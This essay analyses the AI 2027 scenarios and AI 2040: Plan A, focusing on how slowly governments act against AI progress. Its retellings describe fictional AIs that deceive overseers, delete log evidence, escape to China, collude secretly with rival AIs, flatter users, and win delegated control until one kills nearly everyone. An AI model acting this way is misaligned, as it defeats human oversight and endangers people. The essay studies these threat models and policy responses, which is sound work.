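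China's leader commits to nationalising AI research in mid-2026, but it takes about a year to bring the best researchers together, even though no vote is needed. AI 2027 attributes the delay to causes such as companies having to finish their existing work first and chips being in use in the rest of the economy. In contrast, the theft of Agent-2 takes less than two hours, after spies have spent years working their way into the company.

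### Which delays have a reason

Secrecy explains more of the government's lateness than any other cause in the story. OpenBrain cites the danger of its models as a reason not to inform the public, so the gap between what it has and what outsiders know keeps growing. Giving every legislator a brilliant AI assistant wouldn't fix this, because the assistants would have no information about Agent-4 either. Since secrecy makes the government learn late, the remedy is a duty to disclose, which could come from a law or an added clause in the defence contract.

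AI 2027 attributes the response of most informed officials to disbelief. In May, superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to them, and it is easy to dismiss a doubling or tripling of research speed as the work of good personal assistants. The AI Futures Project bases this on the past decade, when most people, including experts, seem to have underestimated AI progress, but it admits that its systematic evidence is limited.

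Advice from Agent-3 probably wouldn't do much to cure officials' disbelief. On politics, it repeats the median view of newspapers and educated elites, unless it knows the person asking disagrees, in which case it agrees with them. On the AI race, it gives OpenBrain's staff a sober-sounding answer that current methods seem to be working well so far. A sceptical official who consulted it would likely come away reassured. In this story, officials have reasons for the disbelief that constrains them, at least until August, when the pace of the preceding months becomes impossible to ignore.

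Procurement is a weaker explanation. *AI 2027* attributes the Defense Department's slow adoption of OpenBrain's models in late 2026 to bureaucracy and purchasing rules. But it also imagines the department using an "Other Transaction" agreement, a type of contract exempt from many of those rules, with a high-priority rating. The AI Futures Project isn't at all confident in this detail. If it is right, the government has already avoided much of the paperwork, and the remaining delay must have another cause, perhaps training staff or connecting the new system to old ones. AI that matched skilled humans could do a good part of that work too.

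The White House and OpenBrain's leaders share a fear of China, which gives them a reason to keep going that better advice would not remove. In September that fear decides the argument over whether to shelve Agent-4, because DeepCent is only two months behind. But a three-week halt for tests would still have left OpenBrain about five weeks ahead. The safety team asks for an open-ended halt, until it finds out what is wrong, and nobody in the story proposes a fixed limit. The leaders may have feared that three weeks would turn into three months.

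AI 2027 gives no cause for some other delays. In the footnote about Congress, "too slow" restates the delay without explaining it. The August agreement between the government and OpenBrain includes an emergency shutdown system for datacentres where anyone detects something suspicious. In September, probes that read Agent-4's internal activity show it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to, and the story doesn't mention the shutdown system again. Perhaps the officials never hear of the warnings, or the warnings seem too weak to justify a shutdown.

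The oddest omission in AI 2027 is the government's own use of AI. Over the summer, OpenBrain's leaders start to consult Agent-3 on strategy, including how to manage their relationship with the government. The President has seen an early version of Agent-3, and fifteen White House staff are among those who know about the company's most secret work, but nobody in the government seems to use Agent-3 to prepare a position or draft a treaty. The closest the scenario comes to an explanation is the President's worry in August that the AIs may be flattering him and might not be on his side. That would be a good reason to keep them out of military command, but it is less obviously a reason to avoid using them to draft memos.

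### The managers also fall behind

OpenBrain's staff can't keep up with their AI systems. In January each researcher starts managing a team of AIs. By June most of them can't contribute anything useful, and some do harm by micromanaging. The best researchers still help, but when they suggest an idea, the AIs often reply at once that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. These researchers go to bed and wake up to another week's worth of progress, although at ten times the normal pace of research, a night's sleep is closer to three or four days of progress. They work in shifts around the clock and are burning out. Without any humans, the company's research would slow by half.

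At this point OpenBrain has the problem that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe for governments, except that its leaders are willing to delegate. They are sceptical of Agent-3's advice at first but defer to it more as its short-term decisions turn out well. That record is less informative about decisions whose effects are hard to judge, including most of those that matter in September, because Agent-3 tends to give answers that please the leaders.

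By then people inside the company talk about what "Agent-4" thinks and does as if it were one colleague. AI 2027 compares the AIs' relationship with the staff to the company's relationship with its board of directors. Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily operations. Agent-3 checks its work, but Agent-4's thinking is as unreadable to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people.

The AI Futures Project works out how much checking the company can afford. If OpenBrain spends 1% of its computing power on monitoring, with a monitor that costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-4, it can check

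0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1,

or a tenth of what Agent-4 does. Doubling the budget would double the share, at the cost of research. A person would then have to read whatever the monitor flags, and that step doesn't get faster.

Executives still make some decisions quickly. They keep Agent-2 and Agent-3 in-house without much agonising, and in July they give outside evaluators one week with Agent-3-mini and release it despite alarming preliminary results. Stopping is much harder for them. In September the safety team presents its case against Agent-4 in a series of very tense meetings. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, and they haven't shelved the model by the time the memo leaks. If the meetings lasted two weeks, OpenBrain did about two years' worth of research in that time.

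The company decides no faster than the government on the one question where both face the same choice. Its executives have better information, an AI adviser and no legislature to persuade, but they still hesitate because they don't know whether the warnings are real and don't want to lose the race. An official in their position might well have done the same.

In October the two groups sit on one committee. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense employee protests. He stays and, pretending to be neutral, suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed. The worried researchers want to stop all internal use of Agent-4, and the committee has to vote.

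## AI 2027 after the vote: committees that take advice from AI

*AI 2027* splits into two endings when the committee votes 6 to 4. In the slowdown ending the majority wants to stop and reassess, while in the race ending it wants to keep using Agent-4. If the same ten people vote in both, only two of them vote differently. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. They then worked out how humans would most likely stay in control from the same starting point. They think the vote to slow down is the better choice but don't endorse much of what follows it. They made their own recommendations later, in the proposal that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents.

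### Slowing down

Public anger and the members' own fears decide the vote. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, because the faction that wants to go faster is still strong. It locks the memory that the model's half a million copies share, which forces them to message each other in English that weaker models can read. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier research. The copies can't coordinate their answers and contradict each other. The company's leaders shut Agent-4 down only after the researchers work out that it has been hiding discoveries so that it could make its successor loyal to itself. According to a footnote, far less evidence would have convinced most people.

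This all seems to happen within October. In May, OpenBrain's own staff got two months to obtain security clearances, so admitting dozens of outsiders within weeks is fast. *AI 2027* doesn't explain the speed, though a few dozen people are easier to check than a whole company.

OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, a model that reasons in English so that people can follow it. Safer-1 is less capable. It multiplies the pace of research by 20, whereas Agent-4 had reached 70. A month of deliberation used to let through

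30 days × 70 = 2,100 days

of research at the old pace, and now lets through 30 × 20 = 600. For the government, this is worth as much as learning to decide three and a half times faster. But DeepCent hasn't slowed down, and by December the two companies have models of similar ability.

### A month to merge an industry

In November the President tries to protect OpenBrain's shrinking lead with more computing power. He negotiates a mild form of nationalisation with the leaders of the other American AGI companies, who accept it in return for a place in the project. He then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies closest behind OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to it. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises to 50%, the figure officials had calculated in August.

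The legal process would normally take longer. The Defense Production Act is best known for letting the President put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. His authority under it to close five companies' main projects and make them sell their computers is much less clear. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, firms planning a large merger usually have to notify the government and wait 30 days, and a request for more documents can add months. Any company that objected could also go to court, and courts can rule quickly. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later.

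AI 2027 explains the merger's speed in a footnote. The companies' leaders cooperate, so they don't sue, and they accept token payments. This is a good reason, because lawsuits by the leaders would take time, and a government that wants a merger can end its waiting period early. But the footnote covers only the leaders. Shareholders would have strong reason to sue if their company sold its most valuable equipment for a token sum, and so might customers who had already paid to use it. An agreement and a presidential order within a month seem plausible, especially after the planning in August, but a settled merger of six companies in that time doesn't.

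The merged leadership then writes rules for itself. The Oversight Committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve changes to the Spec, the document that sets out the AIs' goals and rules. Orders that the committee formally approves outrank those of any project leader. All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, so nobody can secretly use superintelligent help to plot against the others.

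Some committee members fantasise about taking over the world, so the rules deliberately slow the committee down. *AI 2027* doesn't specify whether the full committee's sign-off has to be unanimous, but if it does, one member can block a change indefinitely. Better AI wouldn't remove the need for these rules, because it wouldn't make the members trust each other more and would give them more to fight over.

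### Two attempts at a deal with China

By December China fears that America's fivefold advantage in computing power will become an insurmountable lead. It wants both countries to slow down and is considering war if it can't get that. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international research project and an international regulator, but do nothing. Engineers in both countries have been working on ways to enforce an agreement, but neither government is convinced that these would guarantee the other's honesty, and neither wants to be seen as giving in. AI 2027 suggests in an appendix that AI could produce reliable lie detectors for checking whether officials are cheating on an agreement, but notes that politicians wouldn't want such devices to spread because they would find it harder to lie.

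In February 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-3, which outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. It is strongest at AI research but also superhuman at giving advice. Its 400,000 copies each think 75 times faster than a person, and they keep reports ready on the hundred questions a user seems most likely to ask. OpenBrain's chief executive consults it on most of his decisions, and the President consults it on geopolitics.

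When they ask for a strategy, Safer-3 sets out three: hold back and let China get ahead, race to an overwhelming advantage at the risk of war, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. The President talks to his advisers and the committee and chooses to race. The AI has cut the preparation of this decision to almost nothing, but the choice is still his, and he gambles that China won't go to war. Five months pass before he signs a treaty. At Safer-3's multiplier of 200, that would be

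150 days × 200 = 30,000 days,

or about 82 years of research at the old pace, far beyond the point where the easy discoveries run out. By then a better measure of the delay is what the factories make in the meantime, which is increasingly robots, drones and missiles.

At a summit in June, some of the American delegates wear earpieces through which Safer-4, a superintelligence, advises them. The Chinese use laptops connected to their own model, DeepCent-2, and in practice the two AIs steer the talks. The Americans suspect that DeepCent-2 is misaligned and offer a set of tests. The Chinese have older models run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. But DeepCent-2 has long been in charge of security at the datacentres, so the result is weak evidence that it is aligned, and the talks make no progress.

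In July DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without its Chinese overseers' knowledge and admits that it doesn't care about China. The two AIs quickly agree on how to divide the resources of space, with a public treaty as a decoy. They will design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce the terms, and chips that can run nothing else. Both countries will gradually replace their old chips with the new ones. If either country reneges when 30% of its chips have been replaced, it has to fight that 30% as well as its rival. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while the Chinese leaders hear only about the decoy.

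The governments accept the treaty in the same month. Their distrust matters less because each can check the other's compliance by inspecting its chips. Both also get nearly everything they want, so neither has to look weak. *AI 2027* also cites public support for a deal and unease about the pace of events. The remaining delay comes from making and installing the chips, which takes several months.

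### The race ending

When the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place. In November Agent-4 produces Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4, and OpenBrain starts to use it internally "after some debate". Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop, and makes sure none appears. The committee is delighted with Agent-5's offers to speed up datacentres, business and defence research, and gives it more freedom.

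That same month, China asks for a pause and offers unprecedented concessions. Most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he should stop while he is winning, and he nods, making one of the quickest decisions in either ending.

From December the most powerful members of Congress, the cabinet and the military leadership can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most of them do so for hours every day. Within a few months it is a trusted adviser to most senior officials. A year earlier the Defense Department had been buying OpenBrain's models slowly because of its purchasing rules. AI 2027 doesn't explain what became of those rules, but in its account officials rush to use Agent-5 because it is extremely useful and those who refuse it lose out to rivals who accept. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics, only faster and better than anybody else, and the scenario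 doesn't assume it has hypnotic powers of persuasion.

By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always give it, so in effect they have delegated those decisions. The generals are uneasy about taking humans out of the loop but accept it because Agent-5 has persuaded them that China is building terrifying weapons. Chinese AIs are making the same case in Beijing.

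As in the slowdown ending, the AIs reach a deal before the governments do. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 agree in 2028 to support each other against the humans. In 2029, after what *AI 2027* calls "much AI-assisted debate", America and China end their arms race and replace their AIs with Consensus-1. In this ending neither country's AI is loyal to it, so the treaty serves only the AIs, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone.

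### Elections, summits and missing votes

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the 2028 presidential election takes place on schedule and stays mostly fair. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, but the committee members support different candidates and can read each other's logs. They agree to give both major parties the same access to it, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might otherwise go to the press. The Vice President is trailing badly in March, but the treaty lifts his ratings and he wins easily. He accepts his party's nomination in May, whereas recent conventions have taken place in July or August, though the early date may just be a mistake.

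The race ending doesn't mention the election. The President's second term ends in January 2029 and the Constitution bars him from a third, so a successor presumably takes office between the arms race and the treaty. Since Agent-5 advises everybody, it may not matter much who that is. The forms of government survive, and leaders still lead and managers still manage, because Agent-5 prioritizes success over speed. It mostly follows the rules and works through existing institutions until nobody can stop it.

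Neither ending includes a Senate vote on the treaty, although the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve one. A president can avoid this by calling the deal an executive agreement, but that would be an odd way to settle a bargain that commits the country to replacing its AI chips. Public enthusiasm might have carried the treaty through the Senate in weeks. Kokotajlo and colleagues may have left the vote out as a detail, or they may have assumed that Congress no longer matters.

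Congress comes up again during the campaign, when the opposition candidate wants it to control the AIs. The Vice President replies that Congress "would be much too slow". This argument is weak, since by then Safer-4 is helping government officials manage an economic upheaval and speeding up drug approvals at the FDA, and it could help legislators too. But he is speaking as a candidate in a debate, and he has a motive to oppose the idea, because the President and several of his allies sit on the committee that would lose its power.

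An appendix leaves open what happens to the committee after the election. If its members stay divided, the AIs won't serve only one side, and Congress could gain real influence. If a few members purge the rest, they could probably keep power indefinitely.

### Buterin's objection

In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that the leading AI in the race ending gains godlike powers while everybody else's capabilities "stay in roughly the same place". Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, pointed out that the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people in 2030 can't protect themselves against a virus. He estimated that better indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, prompt warnings to infected people threefold and a modest boost to the immune system by half as much again. Together that comes to

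4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18,

which he thought enough to stop even measles from spreading.

Buterin granted that much of government still runs on pen and paper, but he didn't expect that to last in the world AI 2027 describes. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. Governments might not need to give everyone an AI adviser to guard against manipulation. If everything important happens within one election cycle, the people who most need one are politicians, civil servants and some company staff, and Buterin said that many of them already consult several AIs.

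In the race ending of AI 2027, officials become far better informed and decide faster, but all their advice comes from Agent-5 and related AI systems, so they have no second opinion. In the slowdown ending, the President's merger of AI companies eliminates most of the American companies that might have provided one.

In an online discussion, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) saw no contradiction. He imagined that the leading companies and their AIs would buy up, partner with or crush their competitors during 2028, though he admitted that this isn't explicit in the scenario. Nobody else would then have an adviser that was both nearly as capable and trustworthy. DeepCent's models are also misaligned, and American officials wouldn't trust them anyway. Kokotajlo thought that even a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American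 companies were within three months of each other, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

Tom Davidson answered in the same discussion that a six-month lag seemed tolerable, because an AI takeover would also have to wait years for factories and robots. The scenario's dates support his view, since Consensus-1 attacks in mid-2030, about two and a half years after officials begin to rely on Agent-5. Even an ordinary building agency could install many air filters in that time, but nobody asks it to because the officials trust the AI. Kokotajlo thought that a misaligned AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and quietly neglect those that would work, without enough people agreeing that this was suspicious.

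Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubted that institutions would build defences in advance. He asked why, if defensive AI stays ahead, nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by AI. His example supports Kokotajlo's side, though it concerns what society bothers to build rather than how fast it could build it.

### Three companies in close competition

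The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from nearly the situation that Kokotajlo had found more hopeful. Two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, begin 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain. The scenario keeps the dates of AI 2027 but assumes that the US government reacts "somewhat more competently". This better reaction is partly a premise and partly a result of competition, which pushes the companies to release strong models early, so the public and the government learn sooner what AI can do.

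In May or June, a NeuroMorph model updates a hospital's software and removes a safety check, and four patients die. Within two months, Congress passes a bill that makes AGI companies hand over their models for national security tests, and it approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. In AI 2027, Congress does nothing visible until October. Here, Congress had been debating the bill for a long time, so the deaths only had to persuade the last members whose votes it needed.

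On 10 October a whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other's alignment under the supervision of the Department of Energy. Within a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has already deleted the worst evidence from its logs, but experts judge it more likely than not to be misaligned. People decide how to respond to that uncertainty, and the President orders Agent-4's shutdown by the end of the month, at most three weeks after the leak.

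Agent-4 has meanwhile escaped to China, and early in November the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. The explanation in AI 2027 no longer works here, because OpenBrain led the American race until the shutdown and the AI Futures Project doesn't mention OpenBrain consenting to the sale. Such a company would probably go to court, as the steel companies did.

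The pace then increases. Agent-4 publishes its own weights, the files needed to run it, and offers its services to dozens of governments. Within weeks, the US imposes sanctions, offers a share of its computing power to countries that accept inspections, and gives close allies limited votes on its new Oversight Committee. On 4 December Iran attacks an Elaris datacentre with drones. American leaders are tempted to carry on regardless, but Elara-3 persuades them to make a deal, and the three AIs negotiate the terms. The US, China and a handful of other countries sign a treaty less than four weeks after the attack, again with no mention of the Senate. The treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power on 1 January, because the safer chips will take nearly a year to make.

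In a comment published with the scenario, Kokotajlo wrote that these events felt "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but he took them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop games. However, the games are a poor guide to how quickly leaders could act. One reader thought the scenario made the government and the public far too competent. He cited polls in which people ranked AI among their least important concerns, and he expected the hospital deaths to fade from the news within days.

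The AI Futures Project identifies one delay that more capable AI wouldn't remove. Elara-3 has to wait for people's permission before important decisions, especially any that would break laws or violate norms, because its makers want people to make those decisions. Agent-4 doesn't ask for permission, and it helps criminals so that frightened governments will hire it to fight crime.

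## AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario that slows the technology to the pace of governments

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow the laboratories down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the group's earlier *AI 2027* and its sequel about three rival companies, governments try to catch up with laboratories that keep getting faster. Kokotajlo wrote *Plan A* with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean, Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead, and the group calls it the least bad plan they know of.

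Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040: Plan A* predicts that a slower timeline would ease several problems at once, including governments having too little time to work out policy.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but chose not to be a co-author this time, defends the plan on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He fears that the world could go from basically normal to under the control of a superintelligence within a year or two. He thinks even a nimble and competent government would struggle to respond in that time, and that the American government is neither. His point about time is well reasoned, since it would hold even for a government with excellent staff and good AI tools, but his point about the American government is closer to a complaint.

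### Slowing the other clock

Officials can reduce progress per decision in two ways. They can decide faster, which AI advisers are meant to help them do, or they can lower the progress multiplier, as they do in Plan A.

Suppose that two countries need two years to negotiate a treaty. If their laboratories work at OpenBrain's pace of September 2027, the cost is

730 days × 50 = 36,500 days,

or a hundred years of research at the old pace, probably more than there is to find before progress hits its limits. If both countries have stopped their laboratories first, the cost is close to zero and the diplomats can have their two years. Commenters in the AI Futures Project's discussion of the plan note that it does begin with a temporary full shutdown.

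In Plan A, the order to shut down has to be given before the slowdown begins, so that first decision must be made quickly. It leaves more time for all the later ones.

### The dates

| When | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | An AI Transparency Act changes little | Congress |
| 2028 | AI dominates the presidential election | Voters |
| 2028 or 2029 | The US decides to seek a slowdown | The President |
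| Late 2020s | The US and China agree on joint control of AI chips | Both governments |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a rising ceiling | Both governments, in step |
| 2033 | Every American starts to receive a "citizen's dividend" | Presumably Congress |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at the level of top human geniuses | Both governments |
| About 2040 | Governments hand AI the final say over the gravest decisions, and superintelligence follows | Both governments |

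The first two rows come from SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. The third comes from Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise. He wants the US to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to join. A signature in 2029 fits these dates, though Alexander dates it only to the late 2020s.

Several alarming episodes convince American leaders that they have no control over AI while the race continues, but analysts keep telling them that China would pull ahead if the United States slowed down alone. So the President proposes a joint regime with China. China accepts because it shares the worry and, since it is losing the race, prefers an enforced tie.

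The two countries each assume that the other will cheat. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. Then they look for the chips that already exist. Most are in datacentres that use whole power plants' worth of electricity, and sales records help locate many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries move their chips to licensed sites, where the other's auditors can check what they are running.

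According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. For a president to sign in early 2029 with the equipment ready, work on it must start in 2027 or early 2028, before the election that is supposed to produce the political will. The scenario includes an earlier crash programme to do this work, but somebody has to fund it while AI is still one issue among many.

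### How long real treaties took

Alexander compares the plan with three arms-control agreements (START and New START between Washington and Moscow, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran) to judge how long such a deal might last. These agreements also give an idea of how long it might take to negotiate.

Talks on the first START treaty opened in 1982. The two sides signed it in 1991, and it took effect in 1994. New START went much faster. Barack Obama took office in January 2009 and signed it in April 2010, the Senate consented that December, and it took effect in February 2011. A president who takes office in January 2029 and moves at the same pace would sign in April 2030 and have a treaty in force in February 2031, by which time superintelligence has arrived in the world without a deal.

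Obama also had an easier job. American and Russian inspectors had been counting each other's missiles since the 1990s, and neither country had to ask private companies for anything. Plan A needs new technology, and its inspectors would enter the datacentres of some of the world's most valuable firms. But fear speeds up decisions, and the leaders in Plan A are much more frightened than anyone was in 2009.

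The White House saved time on the Iran deal by not sending it to the Senate as a treaty. The deal took about twenty months to go from an interim agreement to a final text, but the next president withdrew from it in May 2018, a little over two years after it took effect. START and New START, which did go through the Senate, were in force for a total of about thirty years, with a fourteen-month gap between them, although Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026. Three cases don't establish a rule, but a president who skips the Senate to get a deal in 2029 risks having his successor abandon it in 2033, when the plan has barely begun.

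### The limit at the other end

Alexander is as worried about going too slowly as about going too fast. If the two countries delay for fifty years, he expects the agreement to collapse and the race to start again. The technology also gets cheaper, and once a dangerous AI can be trained on the kind of equipment a university owns, inspectors cannot find every computer capable of training one.

The hidden chips set the tightest limit. The AI Futures Project assumes that China is secretly using the missing 1.5% of chips to train a military AI, and calculates that this would take a little over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A 60-day review would therefore use up less than 2% of a margin of at least 3,650 days, and would no longer allow years of research to happen before a decision.

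Under these terms, a regulator could hold dozens of such reviews, one after another, before the margin ran out. Governments can work at roughly their usual pace, but they don't know exactly when the deadline will come.

From the early 2030s the two countries raise the ceiling on AI capabilities together, at the same rate. Existing companies still train and sell the models. The countries stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when the models match the best human minds, and use vast numbers of them to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. Alexander writes that this stage should last about ten years, but also that it could end around 2040, which is only about five years after it starts.

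A commenter in the AI Futures Project's thread asked why governments with enough resolve for Plan A don't remove the deadline by destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the deal then fell apart, he thought, rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which diplomats could use to restore the deal. The group had considered a similar option, a much longer halt called Plan S. A team member answered that the idea was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter more in a world without any others. He imagined talks on restarting AI dragging on in 2040 while the hidden project was a few years from automating its own research.

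The two disagree more about intelligence agencies than about AI. The commenter thought the agencies were more than 70% likely to discover a hidden project, which would then be bombed.

### A slow decade with a doubling economy

"AI 2040: Plan A" slows AI research but allows rapid economic growth. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". Governments in the scenario cap growth at one doubling a year, according to Rodriguez and Cox. World output grows about 200-fold over the 2030s, which is between seven and eight doublings.

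In Plan A the economy doubles every year, so a legislature has to deal each year with as much change as 3% annual growth would bring in about 23 years. A tax law that takes two years to draft and pass would take effect in an economy four times the size of the one its drafters studied. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work, compared with roughly half of the whole population today, so income tax, unemployment insurance and pensions would all need replacing within a few years.

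The plan's answer is the citizen's dividend, which starts in 2033 at $25,000 a person. For today's population that would come to about $8.5 trillion a year, more than the federal budget for 2025. Congress would have to agree to it while most white-collar workers were losing their jobs. By 2035 the dividend has risen to $1.6 million, a 64-fold increase over two years in which the economy should only have quadrupled. Alexander explains that the prices of most goods collapse, so the dividend follows the production of computing power. This makes the scenario's dollar amounts hard to compare with today's.

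Pegging the dividend lets Congress vote once on a formula, after which the payment rises automatically, as Social Security payments have risen with prices since the 1970s. If the formula is wrong, Congress has to fix it in an economy that has doubled again since the problem appeared.

Similar joint supervision covers the rest of the economy. If the US grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the US economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and the US could crush China. The two countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that both can monitor. These zones need borders, permits, inspectors and courts, and Alexander doesn't say in his account how long governments take to set them up.

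### Where AI helps the governments

AI systems do much of the supervising in Plan A. Models from other companies and other countries monitor everything an AI does in the licensed datacentres and refer anything suspicious to people. This removes much of the waiting, but the last step, in which a person decides whether the alarm is real, is no faster than before. The governments can accept that delay because nobody is racing.

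Politicians also get better forecasts. Astral Codex Ten gives this as the AI Futures Project's answer to how a gridlocked political system would find the will to take all these measures. The group hopes that forecasting tools will grow into a range of trusted advisers for voters, journalists and officials. These could show convincingly that a policy would work and that the alternative would be mass poverty or worse.

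Politicians might still ignore AI advisers because they prefer loyal ones, a worry MacAskill and Moorhouse raised. A forecaster with a long public record of being right would be harder to ignore, and voters could consult the same one. But that trust takes years to earn. The advisers would be at their best in the mid-2030s, but the decision the whole plan depends on comes in 2028 or 2029, when the available models will be weaker and will have had much less time to build a record.

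### A regulator with 200 people

Plan A limits algorithmic improvements as well as chips. The most detailed criticism of how the plan would work is a short story in the AI Futures Project's comment thread, in which the commenter imagines an American AI safety institute trying to enforce these limits.

In "AI 2040: Plan A", an Indian company publishes a paper about making its AI smoother to use, and India's lenient regulator approves it. Academics tell the American institute that the model somehow seems cleverer too. The institute has only 200 people, because an organisation can't easily more than double in size each year, and it is also answering letters about biased European models and an ocean datacentre that harms fish. By the time its talks with the Indians make progress, the Europeans and two American companies have probably copied the technique. A month later, there are signs that the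 technique makes models more inclined to scheme. After another month, the institute calls the President, who is busy with a speech about the fish and a war in the Middle East.

The commenter concluded that such a system couldn't slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. He granted that the staff would have good AI assistants, but he didn't believe these would cure the dysfunction, and he said this might be the main point of disagreement.

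I think he is half right. AI would do the emails, the drafting and the checking of the Indian paper well, and they account for some of the two months. It would not help in the same way with the President's diary. Also, an institute that doubles its staff every year would only keep pace with an economy that doubles every year.

The plan relies on such regulators more than it first appears. Companies in Plan A must publish their research, which gives them less reason to invest in ideas that rivals can copy at once. Another commenter objected that being first is still worth a lot. A third reported that Romeo Dean had accepted a similar point on a podcast, saying that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation. If so, the plan needs alert regulators to limit progress on algorithms, even though its limit on chips can work with a slow government.

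Algorism, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that inspection can expose evidence without making anyone act on it. An official may interpret an ambiguous result however suits him, and no treaty clause forces him to report a finding that embarrasses his president. OpenBrain's leaders did much the same with the evidence against Agent-4. Under Plan A, foreign auditors would at least have been looking at the same results.

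### Who is "the United States"?

The American side of the plan has drawn the most doubt. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that an alarmed president seems to choose a strategy and then quickly compel the laboratories, reorganise the country's computing power and bind it to a decade-long regime. He argues that an election mandate does not supply the administrative apparatus for this, because private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, states have a say over energy and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate.

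Alexander concedes much of this in advance. The group chose to have America make only good decisions in the scenario, while every other country behaves normally, which includes trying to thwart America. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten found that premise so implausible that smaller flaws hardly mattered. One said that only Nixon could have opened relations with China, and suggested that this deal would likewise need a president from the right.

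Kokotajlo puts the odds of Plan A at between 5% and 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. That is a fair reply to anyone who reads the plan as a prediction, but it doesn't answer Friedman's complaint that the steps would take too long even under a president who wanted them. A president who makes good decisions, as the plan assumes, would still have to wait for court rulings.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the politics might move too fast for the plan. Candidates in the 2028 campaign propose increasingly dramatic ideas about AI, and he expected the simplest one, a government takeover of the AI companies, to win. He pointed out that the country once banned alcohol. A takeover would spare the President some of Friedman's obstacles, but it would also give one government control of the strongest models while it was trying to convince another that it wasn't racing.

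The announcement might also cause a stock market crash. In the comment thread, the critic who wanted to destroy the chip factories guessed that Plan A's crash would be 30% to 50% as large as the one his own proposal would cause, and he counted a crash among the main political barriers to starting either plan. Legislators would probably react to a crash faster than to a research institute's forecast, which they can ignore for years, because they tend to hear about pension fund losses the same day.

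### A treaty in 2029 and an explosion in 2027

The group changed its forecasts several times in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, three months after the previous forecast, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Lifland's median moved earlier by a similar amount, to mid-2030. An August update by the AI Futures Project (2026) shortened the timelines slightly again.

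On 10 November the AI Futures Project published another post, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". It said it wanted to get the post out quickly because the topic was urgent.

If that is right, the dates in Plan A are too late. Alexander allows a year or two for the passage from a normal world to superintelligence, so an explosion that began in 2027 would end between 2028 and late 2029. A president elected in November 2028 would take office in January 2029 with less than a year left, if any, so the decision would fall to the president already in office.

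Plan A stops AI at the level of the best human minds, which is much easier to agree on before anybody has gone past it. A treaty signed in 2029 would also require the two countries to switch off or lock away systems that already exist, and each would have to believe that the other had kept no copy. The estimate that a hidden project needs more than a decade would probably shrink, because the project could start from a far better model. The leading country would have less reason to sign, since it would be giving up an advantage it already had.

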